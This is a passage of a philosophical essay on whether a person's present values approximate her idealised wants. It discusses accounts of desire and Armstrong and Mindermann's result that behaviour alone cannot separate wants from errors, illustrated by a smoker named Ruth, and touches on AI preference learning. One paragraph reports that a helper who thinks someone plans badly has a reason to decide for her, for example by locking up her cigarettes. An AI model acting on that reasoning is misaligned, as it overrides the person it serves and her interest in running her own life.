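If every mental state became a modified want, we would lose much of the contrast between wanting and believing, which philosophers often explain by *direction of fit*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to statements, which are true if they match the world, and desires to commands, which people fulfil by making the world match them. Philosophers still disagree about what the comparison literally means, but it fits the drinker's case well enough. Because the glass holds petrol, his belief is false, while his desire for gin is only unsatisfied. If his belief were also a want to pour the petrol away, the petrol would both make it false and give him a chance to fulfil it.

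It would also be harder to say that a state is simply a mistake. The drinker is wrong about the glass, and his belief isn't a rough version of some attitude he would be glad to have. A mistake can have good results and still be a mistake, as when someone dials a wrong number and makes a friend.

Calling every mental state a want would also make the word "want" less useful in explanations. Hearing that the drinker reached for the tonic because he wanted gin is informative, since he might have been tidying up. If his beliefs, moods and sensations were all wants, we would learn little more from "because he wanted to" than that something in his mind was involved.

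Thomas Nagel pointed out another thin use of the word in 1970. If the thought of her old age moves a woman to save money, we can say that she wants to be comfortable when she is old. Nagel argued that this desire follows from the fact that the thought moves her, so it need not be one of the causes of her saving. Philippa Foot, who accepted the argument, wrote that "desire" here "indicates a motivational direction and nothing more". In this sense radioman wants to turn on radios and the drinker wants to drink what is in his glass, since each acts intentionally.

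In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden replies that Nagel's argument works only if wanting isn't a causal notion, and he thinks it is. Similarly, if someone has sunburn, it follows that they have been in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn. If Pigden is right, the woman who saves for her old age has a desire that helps cause her to save.

Modified wants reveal even less about a person's actual mental state than the desires Nagel described. He ascribes a desire to someone because of what she has done, whereas a modified want depends on a desire that the person may never have. The man in a low mood might want a new job if he thought about it properly, but that doesn't explain why he stayed in bed this morning.

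### Producing a want and approximating one

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its third step. The proposal is that present values *approximate* ideal wants, but the third step is only that a state can help *produce* one. Missing a train can lead to a marriage, if two people meet on the platform, but it does not approximate being married.

To approximate a want, a state has to favour something close to what the want is for. The low mood favours no job over any other. We could replace it with a talk from a careers adviser and end up with the same ideal want, which suggests that the mood only prompted that want. Radioman's disposition favours turning on radios, but his ideal want is to stop.

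The third step also refers to "some route", while the first refers to ideal reflection. Nearly any mental state can lead to nearly any other by some route. The itch might keep the man awake, and he might then read a book about Antarctica and long to go there. A defender can reply that ideal reflection doesn't include a sleepless night and a lucky choice of book. That is a fair reply to the Antarctic case, but the routes in the table don't depend on luck, so they need a different answer.

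Williams suggests a stricter link than causation. He holds that a desire a person doesn't know they have gives them a reason to do something only if doing it could answer a practical question that the desire helps to raise. Otherwise the desire may explain what they do, but the connection may be merely symbolic. If the woman dreamed of the beach because it stood for her late mother, moving to the coast might have this sort of connection with the dream. The man with the itch wants to know how to stop it, and leaving the bite alone is a sensible answer. The drinker's belief is part of his mistaken answer to the question of where to find some gin, and doesn't raise a practical question itself.

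Someone who would come to want a thing after reflection may not want it yet, even though wants are often dispositions. A boy can want new skates for months while hardly ever thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *standing desire* and reports that some philosophers consider it just a disposition to generate active desires. Someone defending the worry might infer that anyone who would want skates after reflection wants them already. But the boy's standing desire has effects now. He notices a pair of skates in a shop window and is delighted to hear about a sale. Another boy, who would want skates only if a friend took him skating, doesn't have the desire yet and walks past the window without noticing.

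However, requiring present values to resemble ideal wants creates a problem. The person who has never tasted pineapple has no present mental state resembling the desire she would have after a bite. If the resemblance must be close, some ideal wants will have no matching present value, so we can't use them to define what she values now. If we loosen the requirement until her untested liking for pineapple counts, it becomes hard to exclude the itch. A defender therefore needs an independent way to say which present states are the right kind to approximate a want.

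### What a want does

Lauria and Deonna (2017, *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*) describe two main conceptions of desire, one as a motivational state and the other as a positive evaluation. On a common version of the motivational view, a person desires something if and only if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring it about.

This definition excludes the drinker's belief, because someone who hated gin could have the same belief and leave the glass alone. Williams notes that we can describe the drinker's desire as a desire for gin or for what is in the bottle. The definition allows both, though the desire for what is in the bottle would disappear without the false belief. The definition also excludes the itch, which is only a sensation, but includes the urge to scratch.

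The low mood doesn't count either, since the man isn't trying to bring anything about by having it. But it can change what his wants lead him to do without changing how strong they are. According to the encyclopedia, a parent who feels low or very sleepy may be less ready to act for a child's good, though the parent doesn't care about the child any less.

The grudge makes the woman leave her sister's name off guest lists, which the definition counts as evidence of a want. But she also wishes her sister had come to the wedding, which she can't change now. The encyclopedia gives similar examples, such as desiring never to have been born. Defenders of the definition can call these wishes rather than desires. Yet the wish about the wedding may reveal more of what she values than her guest lists do, so a theory of present values shouldn't ignore it.

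The definition counts radioman as wanting to turn on radios, because he does whatever he believes will get them turned on. It also has trouble with a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault. Her nerves may make her serve that way, though she doesn't want to double-fault. One solution is to require a desire to have the biological *function* of producing action. Her belief doesn't have the function of causing double faults, so it doesn't count as a desire to double-fault. This might exclude radioman's state too, if a blow to the head caused it. But it would be surprising if we had to know how he came to be this way before we could say whether he wants to turn on radios.

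Flint thought it unlikely that an AI would do much good by acting on a wise person's dreams. But dreams and desires are both psychological phenomena, so Flint asked for a principle that would explain why we should use the desires. The motivational view gives part of an answer, because it doesn't count a dream as a want. One difference is that the world can fulfil a desire, whereas nothing would count as fulfilling a dream that your teeth are falling out. Flint also considered changing the extrapolated person so that she always dreamed about what she would otherwise have wanted, but objected that this already assumes that desires are the right thing to look at.

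Flint asks about the dreams a person would have after reflection, whereas the dream about the beach comes before it. A theory could let today's dreams influence reflection and still give no weight to the dreams of the wiser self. But the difference between dreams and desires explains only how an AI could act on a person's wants, not why it should. An AI could also fulfil radioman's disposition to turn on radios by filling his house with them and turning them all on, which would probably do him no good.

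### Seeming good

Quinn held that a disposition to act in a certain way can't by itself make it sensible to act that way. The person must also think that doing so would lead to something good or away from something bad. He was sure that his urge to turn on radios gave him no reason to do so, but unsure whether it was a desire. The claim that we *want* only what seems good to us therefore goes further than Quinn's.

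This requirement excludes radioman, who sees nothing good about a radio being on, and the drinker's belief, since thinking that a glass contains gin isn't thinking that gin is good. But it doesn't clearly separate desire from belief, because a man who has given up drinking can believe that a wine is excellent without wanting any. Some philosophers hold that desires are beliefs about reasons, but they need to explain what this man lacks.

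The man with the itch would think it good to be rid of it, so his desire passes the test. The grudge may fail, because the woman might see nothing good in her sister's unhappiness and still hope to hear that the sister's holiday went badly. Dreams pose the opposite problem, because almost anything, even marrying a lighthouse, can seem good until the dreamer wakes.

The low mood is the hardest case. While it lasts, the man's friends, garden and favourite music may not seem good to him at all. If he values only what seems good to him, he has stopped valuing them and will start again when his mood lifts. It is more natural to say that he values them throughout, but the mood stops him from feeling it. We could appeal to how things would seem to him in better spirits, but then we would be using an idealisation to decide which of his present states count.

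Smithies and Weiss have other objections to requiring a thought about goodness. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no concept of the good. In Nomy Arpaly's version of the story, Huckleberry Finn feels sympathy for Jim and helps him escape from slavery, though he believes that morality requires him to turn Jim in. If Huck valued only what he thought good, his sympathy wouldn't count, even though it is probably the best thing about him.

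Smithies and Weiss replace the thought with a feeling. They start from *basic desires*, which we have for no further reason. Someone who takes cod liver oil for her joints needn't feel attracted to it, because her desire to take it comes from a belief and a basic desire to avoid pain. In their view, having a basic desire for something means feeling, or being disposed to feel, positively about it or negatively about its absence. Huck's sympathy then counts, and so does the woman's grudge if picturing the ruined holiday pleases her.

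Smithies and Weiss still don't count Radioman's disposition to turn on radios as a desire. They imagine him wondering why he keeps doing it when he neither feels like listening nor enjoys it. He can discover this disposition only by watching what he does. They argue that part of a desire's role, as we ordinarily understand it, is to give people reasons to act, and a mere disposition gives him none. Someone who thinks that a desire can fail to give any reason won't accept this argument, and Quinn left that possibility open.

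The feeling-based account excludes the drinker's belief but counts the itch. Smithies and Weiss treat an unpleasant sensation as a negative feeling about the sensation itself, or perhaps about the state of the body. That seems acceptable, because an itch plausibly involves wanting it to stop. But the account also appears to count the dreamer's joy about the lighthouse, unless we ask how she is disposed to feel when awake.

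Smithies and Weiss suggest that low moods are negative feelings about things in general. Suppose the man feels bad about going out and just as bad about staying in. Their definition then implies that he wants both to stay in and to go out. This isn't a contradiction, because they allow conflicting basic desires, but it seems truer to say that he doesn't feel like doing anything.

Even where the account is right about wants, it may count too many things as values. Smithies and Weiss hold that someone with a sudden desire to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though a much stronger reason not to get sick. He may want to drink the paint, but few people would list paint among the things he values.

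### Endorsing the state or the route

A theorist could instead count a state as a want only if the person endorses it, as Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his craving. This deals with the yen for paint, but people also endorse many things that aren't wants. The drinker endorses his belief that the glass holds gin. A poet might value his low moods because he writes well in them, and the woman might value her dream about the beach.

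Few people endorse an itch, so it probably wouldn't count as a want. Neither would Radioman's disposition, since he can say nothing in its favour. But if he became proud of it, it would count, even if he still saw nothing good about a radio being on. The woman's grudge would count if she was proud of it but not if she was ashamed. In that case, we would have to say that she didn't want her sister to suffer, even while she was arranging a dinner that everyone but her sister could come to.

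A defender might use endorsement only to choose among states that are already wants. But then a separate test of what counts as a want would exclude the belief, the mood and the dream. Endorsement would still leave out Huck's sympathy, which he thinks he ought to resist, and everything that babies want.

Asking what the ideal self would endorse makes the problem worse. Once the man has found a better job, he may be glad he was miserable enough to look for one. He approves of the mood because of what it led to, so his approval doesn't show that the mood was an early version of his desire for the job.

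We might do better to restrict the routes to those whose every step the person's own test *T* accepts. In the notation for update rules, a route takes her from *V*₀ through *V*₁ and *V*₂ to an ideal want. This restriction rules out hypnosis, flattery and the spiral that hacks its viewer's brain, but every route in the table can still pass. The man with the itch has no objection to learning about infections, and the drinker would be very grateful to learn about the petrol. The man in the low mood, the dreamer and the radioman only think about their own experiences. Even the route from the itch to Antarctica only involves reading a library book.

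The woman with the grudge might fail the test, because she may refuse to hear why her sister missed the wedding, which is the first step on the route to making peace. So restricting routes doesn't exclude most of the states that shouldn't count, and it might exclude a want that many people would think is truly hers.

The theorist could also require each step to leave the person wanting nearly the same thing as before. This would block the route from turning on radios to wanting to stop. But it brings back the requirement that present states approximate ideal wants, in a weaker form, because small differences between steps add up. Someone could go from wanting gin to wanting a drink with friends, then to wanting friends round more often, and finally to wanting a bigger house, and it would be odd to conclude that his desire for gin was a desire for a house.

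### Idealising the whole mind

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for an ideal version of each mental state. In the formula *V*(*a*) ≈ *W*(*I*(*a*)), the idealisation *I* applies to the whole agent, and it need not match each of her present states with an ideal want. Translation often works this way. Someone translating "it's raining cats and dogs" into French will use a French sentence for heavy rain, in which no word corresponds to "cats".

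On this view, none of the six states is a modified want, because no single state has an ideal counterpart. That answers the worry, but it seems to prove too much. The woman's love for her sister and the drinker's perfectly good desire for gin also have no counterparts, yet we want to be able to say that reflection would keep her love and remove her grudge.

We can recover some of this by comparing options instead of states. Suppose the woman now rates making peace at 3 out of 10, and her ideal self would rate it at 8 for her on the same scale. Then her present rating is five points too low. We can say this without deciding whether the 8 developed from her love, her hurt feelings or the grudge.

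The other states then affect the ratings without being ratings themselves. The itch raises the value the man gives to scratching, and the low mood lowers nearly everything. The belief makes the drinker rate the glass at, say, 7, when he would give it 0 if he knew what was in it. The dream might add a point to living by the sea. This seems a much better description than calling them all wants. It also lets us describe the person who has never tasted pineapple without saying that she secretly valued it all along. She may give it no rating at all, while her ideal self gives it a high one, so her present values are a poor guide to her ideal wants on this point.

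Turning on radios gets a high score if we infer Radioman's present ratings from what he does, but no score if we infer them from what he feels or thinks good. We have to choose between these methods before we can say how far he is from his ideal self, and facts about his ideal self don't settle the choice. So the whole-mind view needs a separate account of what people value now. We can then use the formula to assess how accurate someone's present values are, but it no longer defines them.

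### Wants without tidy limits

A separate account of present valuing would have to cover many kinds of wants. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveyed them in 2023 while asking what it would mean for an AI to want something. The survey includes careful plans, such as choosing a city and saving up to move there, as well as cravings and the need to sneeze. Someone can want to avoid a dirty alley without being able to say why, or want to avoid talking to people but wish they didn't want to. Someone who wants to paint three rows of five apples implicitly wants to paint fifteen, even if they have never thought of that number.

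Each test for wants excludes something on this list. The requirement that the object of a want seem good is hard to apply to the need to sneeze, and requiring the agent to endorse the want excludes the desire to avoid people. Requiring an active disposition to bring something about may exclude the yearning of someone who only waits for an opportunity. If the need to sneeze counts as a want, it is also less strange to count the urge to scratch an itch.

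One of Benson-Tilsen's examples helps the defender of ideal wants. A person can be drawn to a subculture without a clear idea of what it is, who belongs to it or what to do about the attraction. If they later join and love it, their early interest does look like an unfinished version of the later want, because it was already directed at the subculture and experience filled in the details. The low mood wasn't directed at a new job in this way. So some present states may be modified wants in a harmless sense, but it is hard to include them without including everything else that affects reflection.

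Variety alone doesn't show that every limit on what counts as wanting is wrong. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a narrower idea of wanting might still be useful, and doubts whether all the features we associate with wanting something deeply can occur together, such as using new skills to pursue it, interpreting it sensibly and continuing to want it as one changes. A theorist can therefore choose a narrow notion for a particular purpose, but shouldn't expect it to cover everything we ordinarily call a want.

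The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued in 2024 that values can also lie outside anything normally called a want. In Aronowitz's example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes or feels that the rule against mixing meat and dairy matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, because those values survive in how she divides up her options.

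The argument depends on where such divisions come from. Aronowitz describes an artificial agent that must escape hedge mazes. Its designer first decides what to reward and then works out the simplest map that will earn those rewards. We can learn something about the agent's values from the map, but the map adds nothing to them. People's divisions also come from upbringing, language and the layout of buildings, and people don't recalculate them whenever their values change. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which fits the way French uses a new verb for a new direction. Aronowitz argues that the best explanation of these independent and intelligible patterns is that people's divisions are part of what they value.

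This would allow some values that the other tests miss. The woman with the grudge might forgive her sister, feel no resentment, and still sort her relatives into those who came to the wedding and those who didn't. If so, part of the grudge plausibly remains.

But the argument may count too much as part of what someone values. The French speakers presumably don't value changes of direction. Radioman has to divide rooms into those with silent radios and those without, but that hardly shows he cares about radios. A division can influence what someone chooses without expressing anything they care about, just as a badly designed menu can. Aronowitz's example of Hamza raises the same doubt. Hamza always chooses what he thinks is best for birds, but when he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing and forgets about the visible coatings he knows protect birds. Aronowitz would call him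 ambivalent about birds if he kept doing this. After one purchase, at least, it seems kinder and more accurate to say he loves birds and overlooked something.

Even if divisions aren't values, they complicate the comparison between present and ideal ratings, which assumes that a person and her ideal self rate the same options. Masha divides lunch into meat and dairy, while her ideal self might divide it into what is good for her and what isn't, or into meals she can share with her parents and meals she can't. Masha may have no rating for some of the options her ideal self cares about, which is different from rating them at zero.

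## Whether any behaviour can be read as ideal wants plus error

An observer can see what Masha eats but not how she rates her options. To infer her ideal wants from her behaviour, the observer has to separate what she wants from the errors she makes in pursuing it. If she eats a whole cake, she may love cake or may have poor self-control. The proposal depends on this separation because idealisation is supposed to remove the errors and leave the wants.

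Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an agent's behaviour alone never determines how much of it comes from what the agent wants and how much from error. They were asking how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but a human observer has the same difficulty.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two components. Her *reward function*, here written *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her *planner*, *p*, turns those wants into conduct, and it includes all her skill, biases and weaknesses. Her *policy*, π, specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce her policy:

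*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose Ruth smokes every evening and also asks her friends to help her quit. She could do either without the other, so she has four options. The table gives four accounts of her, each with numbers for how much she wants each option.

| | Likes smoking, plans perfectly | Has the opposite wants, plans perversely | Wants to quit, gives in to cravings | Wants nothing, acts from habit |
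|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes and asks for help | 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Smokes and doesn't ask | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains and asks for help | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Abstains and doesn't ask | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If Ruth plans perfectly, she smokes because she likes it and asks for help because she enjoys the sympathy. If she plans perversely, she always picks the option she wants least, which is to smoke and ask for help. If she gives in to cravings, the craving makes her smoke, and asking for help is then the best she can do. If she acts from habit, she would do the same whatever she wanted.

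The simplest way to idealise Ruth is to keep her wants and give her a perfect planner. All four accounts fit her conduct, but each gives her different ideal wants. The Ruth who likes smoking would carry on as before. The perverse Ruth would give up smoking and stop asking her friends for help. The Ruth with cravings would give up smoking too, but still want their help. The Ruth who acts from habit would have no preference.

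Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she turns down a cigarette on holiday, perhaps her cravings are weaker there, or perhaps she likes smoking only at home. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely and prove that every reward function still fits it, because for any *R* we can choose a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. Any planner *p* and reward function *R* that fit the behaviour also have an opposite pair that fits it equally well. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged.

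The choice of account matters to anyone who wants to help Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that however a helper acts, there is some reward function by which the helper loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would. If a person's behaviour rules out no reward function, the helper can't rule out that one. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that a helper who thinks someone plans badly has a reason to make decisions for her. If Ruth's smoking is an error, locking up her cigarettes seems to help her. They admit that their model does not yet capture a person's interest in running her own life.

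### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The perverse account looks absurd, so it is natural to prefer the simplest account that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function.

Suppose we have the shortest program that predicts everything Ruth does. We can add a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she would do and 0 to anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same construction to show that we can view any agent as maximising something. We could equally set every reward to zero and add a planner that ignores rewards and does what the program predicts. Both versions are only slightly longer than the original program, and no account that fits Ruth could be much shorter, since we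 can work out her behaviour from any of them. Length therefore gives us little basis for choosing between these accounts, and counting running time as well doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to include how strong each of Ruth's biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to treat this effect as a bias and include its size for each product.

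One could object that the reasonable account may also be the shortest way to predict Ruth. If her brain contains both a craving and a plan to quit, a program that describes both might be shorter than any program that doesn't. The constructed accounts would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. This objection to the conjecture seems fair, since even a very complex account can be the simplest one available.

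But it doesn't rule out the perverse account, because "choose the worst option" is about as short as "choose the best", and a dislike of smoking takes no more words to describe than a liking for it. Physicists could also add two minus signs that cancel out, or suppose that angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the choice between two physical theories makes no practical difference if they always give the same predictions. The choice between the two accounts of Ruth's wants does make a difference, because someone who tries to satisfy her wants will do opposite things on each.

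### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose explaining behaviour without ever supposing that people's tastes change or differ in important ways. In their account, people want a few basic things, such as enjoyment of music or social distinction, which they produce from goods they buy, their own time and their skills. Someone who listens to more and more music has the same tastes as before, but practice has made her better at appreciating it, so each hour gives her more of what she always wanted.

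Harmful addictions work the other way round. Suppose Ruth smokes to feel calm, and at first five cigarettes a day give her 10 units of calm. After some years each cigarette gives her only 1 unit instead of 2, so calm has become twice as expensive. If she cuts back only to 8 units, she needs eight cigarettes a day, so she smokes more and feels less calm. If she cut back to 4 units, she would smoke only four. In Stigler and Becker's terms, she becomes addicted because her demand for calm is *inelastic*, meaning she doesn't cut back much on calm when its price rises.

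This approach can explain behaviour because it makes predictions that could turn out false. Stigler and Becker predict that a tax will have little effect on how much addicts use a harmful good, but a relatively large effect if the good is like music. They also expect lasting social changes to affect the young more than the old, even if both have the same tastes, because older people have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. A theorist who says only that Ruth's tastes changed hasn't predicted anything about taxes.

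In other cases the redescription seems to do little more than rename the change. Suppose an advertisement makes Ruth think smoking is glamorous. Stigler and Becker would say that it has lowered the price of glamour, because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that each cigarette now gives her more of it. They insist that this changes more than the language, and they do derive results about how much firms will advertise. But if we may infer a fall in this price from any rise in smoking, no purchase could count as evidence of a new taste. Stigler and Becker complain that changing tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", but unobserved skills and imaginary benefits also provide many, unless we can measure them independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

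They partly acknowledge this, calling their hypothesis both trivial and a demanding challenge. A consistent version of the hypothesis also cannot assume that people care less about the future because it is further off, which is one of the most common explanations of why smokers put off quitting.

Even a successful prediction about taxes wouldn't show what Ruth ideally wants, because the account with both signs reversed predicts the same response. Stigler and Becker say that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented him from using it, though a treatment that reduced the harm would make him better off still. They reach that conclusion by assuming that he makes no mistakes, and his purchases can't confirm that assumption.

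The claim that present values approximate ideal wants carries a similar risk. If Ruth quits, we can say she has got closer to her ideal wants, and if she doesn't, we can say she has made another error. To learn anything from her conduct, we have to say beforehand what will count as an error.

### Assuming what counts as an error

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's wants or planning that observation can't establish. They argue that people must already share some of these, because we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

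According to *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, economists have traditionally and officially judged people's well-being from their choices by assuming that people are 100 percent rational. Kőszegi and Rabin, who wrote the paper, think we can infer both preferences and mistakes from choices under weaker assumptions. For example, someone might pay extra to bet on heads because a coin has just landed tails five times. If we assume that she only wants to win money, we can infer that she wrongly thinks heads has become more likely, and allow for this when we interpret her other bets.

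This works well for bets because hardly anyone doubts that gamblers like winning. It is less clear whether smoking is something Ruth wants or something that gets in her way. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the same economists describe departures from rationality as actions people wouldn't take if they could fully assess the consequences, which is already an idealisation. If we use that idealisation to identify Ruth's errors, we can't also explain it as whatever removes them.

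*A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes instead that mistakes disappear once people have experienced their options. That fits someone who misjudges pineapple because they have never tasted it. But Ruth has smoked thousands of cigarettes, so by this assumption she is no longer mistaken about smoking, unless we also require her to experience a few years without it.

It isn't clear how many assumptions we need to separate an agent's wants from its errors. One reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject the perverse account, and that a few more obvious examples would remove most of the other bad ones. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but thought that reaching the right one would take so much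 information that we would practically be writing it ourselves.

The reader seems right about the sandwich. Assuming that people rarely want to stab themselves doesn't require us to decide which wants are worth having. But examples like this don't answer the question about Ruth, because many people like smoking and many wish they could stop. If we answer it by assuming that a craving is an error, we have already made the judgement that idealisation was meant to supply.

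Another difficulty is saying what is left of a person once the errors are removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who try to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological biases. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with what the agent wants. These economists don't describe the inner agent's psychology, and they take its rationality for granted. If we removed Ruth's craving, her tiredness and her fear of gaining weight, what remained might not be enough of a person to have a view about smoking.

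### Looking inside

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so we might examine how their minds work. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and would lose only if Bob had the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

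If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when those chances are good, which suggests that she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad, she probably wants Bob. We can tell these motives apart without deciding whether money is better than love.

But the parts of Alice's brain aren't labelled as beliefs or preferences. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes knowing what an agent does, knowing the structure of the process inside it, and knowing which parts of that process are things such as beliefs and preferences. We could know every connection in her brain and still be able to swap the labels "belief" and "preference". The essay suggests assumptions that would limit how we assign the labels, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that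 a red face and shouting indicate anger. In its optimistic scenario, a few of these assumptions would be enough to identify a person's preferences. In its pessimistic scenario, beliefs, biases and preferences are so tangled that even many examples wouldn't separate them.

The assumption that preferences are the part that changes slowly could give an awkward result for Ruth. Her craving may have been steady for twenty years, while her resolve to quit appears each January and is gone by February, so the craving would look like the preference. We could use one of the accounts of which mental states count as wants, but most of them would count both the craving and the resolve.

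Armstrong has a simpler example in which we know the whole mechanism and still can't say what the agent wants. The agent keeps pressing the first of two buttons, and changes to the other whenever an outsider flips a switch. The switch might work like coercive brain surgery, so that the agent only ever wants to press the first button. It might free the agent from a tiresome obligation, in which case the agent wanted to press the second all along. Or it might change which button the agent enjoys pressing. The same difficulty about insight and manipulation arose with Clara's novel, but here we have none of the background facts that might help in her case.

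People have many more parts than this agent, so learning about those parts should help more. If Ruth's cigarettes no longer gave her any pleasure and she smoked only to stop feeling ill, that would count against the account on which she likes smoking, whether or not she ought to quit. We would need to judge whether she ought to quit only if we found that she both enjoyed smoking and wished to stop, and we had to decide whether idealisation should remove the enjoyment or the wish.

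### Asking her

The obvious way to find out whether Ruth's smoking is an error is to ask her. *Normative assumptions*, an essay about regret, considers the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. Under that assumption, if Ruth says every morning that she regrets last night's cigarettes, we can treat her smoking as an error. A sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, extends this to other things people say about themselves, but notes that people sometimes lie or mislead.

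Ruth's words can't prove that this assumption is correct, because speaking is also behaviour, and she would say exactly the same things if she liked smoking and sympathy. Sincere answers can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

An experiment can give better evidence of mistakes than a single remark taken at face value. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people an incentive to report which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and if their choices broke a rule they had picked, they could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes, and the experimenters didn't have to decide for them whether to keep the rule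 or the choice.

Ruth could go through something similar. We might show her what she said about quitting alongside a record of what she smoked, and ask which she would like to change. If she drops the plan to quit with some relief, the plan may have been the mistake. This reply uses Ruth's own standards, so it fits the proposal better than an observer's list of errors would. But those are the standards she actually has, and if we idealised them too, we would again need to know which of her answers about them were errors.

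### Denying that there is one true split

Perhaps no fact determines which parts of Ruth's behaviour come from her wants and which come from her errors. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that when we say someone has certain preferences, we are interpreting them rather than reporting a fact about the world. This extends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to the essay, people interpret each other in similar ways because they have similar brains, which makes one interpretation feel like the only possible one. An intelligent machine without our kind of empathy could predict everything we do and conclude, without being wrong, that we are perfectly rational.

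A reader called Veedrac replied that he has an objective preference for a happy life over one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken. He compared preferences to temperature, which we can measure on a scale that rises or falls as things get hotter, though which of two things is hotter is not a matter of interpretation. The essay's author still denied that an arbitrary outside observer would find a specific set of preferences in us, but thought it enough that we can define them using our own empathy and self-reflection.

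Veedrac's reply seems right about agony. Pain feels bad and people try to escape it, and an account on which they secretly love it has to leave out how it feels. How pain feels therefore gives us a reason, independent of Ruth's conduct, to reject the perverse Ruth. It doesn't decide between liking to smoke and wanting to quit, because Ruth may have real feelings on both sides. There may be a fact about each feeling but no further fact about which is the want and which is the error, much as no further fact settled whether illness distorted the singer's rewards in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's television.

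*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests another reason to doubt that there is one true split between wants and error. It rejects the assumption that a reward function can represent human preferences, partly because people construct their preferences and partly because some of their values can't be measured on a common scale. If Ruth partly works out what she wants when someone asks her or offers her a cigarette, she may not have had a complete set of wants beforehand for her planner to act on well or badly.

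Someone who accepts the tracking reading can let an observer choose how to interpret Ruth's behaviour. If smoking is bad for Ruth whatever she wants, the observer can choose the account that treats smoking as an error because that account leads to better advice. This choice openly relies on a judgement about what is good for her. Leaving the choice to the observer would be much stranger on the constitutive reading, because smoking would then be valuable for Ruth under one interpretation and not under another. A constitutive theorist could instead give priority to Ruth's interpretation of herself. Ruth would then count as valuing quitting because she already sees her craving as an intruder.

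## Whether reflection settles on one answer

We may be able to use Ruth's view of her craving to decide where her reflection should start, but we still would not know what she would conclude. If she thought about smoking for long enough, she might decide that it was never worth it, or that life is short and she enjoys it. Her conclusion could depend on how she reflected. Anyone who defines her present values by her ideal wants therefore has to pick one way of reflecting and explain why that one counts.

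The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in 2021. Idealising subjectivism had been something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard. A theorist can choose an idealisation by consulting the agent's actual attitudes, by consulting the attitudes she would have after idealisation, or without considering her attitudes at all. Carlsmith finds serious problems with all three options.

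### Three ways to choose an idealisation

Full information is the most promising idealisation that makes no reference to the agent's attitudes. It clearly corrects simple mistakes, such as Fred's about the boxes. A broader argument for it is that, if no values exist independently of us, someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn that could show she had chosen wrongly.

But a fully informed person may still have to choose between her own convictions. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. He can't consistently keep all these beliefs, and learning more about drowning or charities may not settle which to give up. As Carlsmith points out, anyone who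 agrees with Hume that we can't infer from the facts what to want for its own sake should have expected this, even for someone who knows all the facts.

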